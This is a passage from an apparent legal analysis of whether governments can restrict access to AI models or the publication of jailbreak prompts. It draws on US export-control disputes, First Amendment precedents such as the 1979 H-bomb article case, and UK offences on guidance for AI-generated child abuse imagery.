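Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He considers the legal framework plausible on its face, since the answers might count as controlled technology if they are necessary for developing or using controlled items. But to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would also have to argue that the safeguards were too weak to hold back the dangerous answers. He also notes that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over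 remote access. Congress would hardly need the bill if the department already had that power. The bill was still pending at the end of June.

No court resolved the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and the company dropped its case once it had access again (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The government can therefore try the same theory again, and the next company will have no ruling to rely on.

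Such an order works because one company can switch a model off within hours, but no company can withdraw a text that people have already copied. CNAS proposes that US officials authorise public disclosure of the jailbreaks they receive, but its proposal identifies no power to stop a finder who publishes without asking.

### Free speech and the H-bomb article

An order not to publish would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the US government's power to restrict speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, challenged export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and credits that litigation with helping to establish that "code is speech".

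The rulings are narrower than the slogan. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that the licensing rules for encryption source code were unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but did not decide whether the controls were justified.

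A third case had the opposite outcome. In 2001 a court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting it. The court reasoned that the law targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

Prompts are hard to classify here because they are usually plain English, which looks more like speech than any program does, but people copy them for what they make a machine do. If Congress banned distributing working jailbreaks, a court could follow the New York reasoning to uphold the law. It would have more trouble justifying a ban on describing a jailbreak method.

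Litigation over 3D-printed guns hasn't settled the matter either. In 2016 an appeals court declined to block the federal controls while the case went on, without deciding whether they were constitutional. The government later argued that the dispute was moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files, according to the federal court in western Texas in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023).

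The closest case to a dangerous recipe is from 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as restricted from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article, reasoning that mistakenly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war.

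The order lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case and the magazine ran the article in November. The case shows that an American judge might block publication when the feared harm is large enough, but it doesn't show that the order was lawful, because no higher court ruled on it.

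The government would start in a weaker position with a prompt. No statute makes jailbreaks secret from birth, and a judge would want evidence of a grave and direct danger. Assembling that evidence might take longer than rediscovering the prompt. The H-bomb order failed, as many embargoes do, because someone it didn't bind also had the information.

Criminal law applies to some people whom a court order would not cover. US federal law makes it a crime to distribute information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the distributor intends it to be used for a violent crime, or knows that the recipient plans to use it for one. A researcher who publishes a warning does not intend this, but someone who sends a jailbreak to a known terrorist might. Prosecutors would still have to show that the prompt counts as information about the weapon.

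### The British offence

The United Kingdom has gone further on child sexual abuse. Since 2015 it has been a crime in England and Wales to possess a "paedophile manual", meaning any item that contains advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. The maximum sentence is three years. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, extends the offence to guidance on using AI to make child abuse images. It also creates a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, for AI tools designed to make such images.

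A prompt that gets an image generator to produce such material could plausibly count as guidance. The offence is possession, so keeping the prompt private or sharing it only with a vetted group makes no difference. Each recipient would need a defence as well. The 2015 law provides one for people with a legitimate reason, but a court decides afterwards whether the reason was good enough, so an independent researcher can't be sure in advance that the defence will hold.

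In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for this kind of abuse. The state would choose the recipients, and a finder couldn't make sharing the prompt with other testers lawful by having them sign an agreement. The new provisions apply only once they come into force, so a finder in Britain should check the current law before saving or sending such a prompt. The safest course is to report the failure to the developer or the Internet Watch Foundation, the charity that handles reports of this material, and ask what they may lawfully receive.
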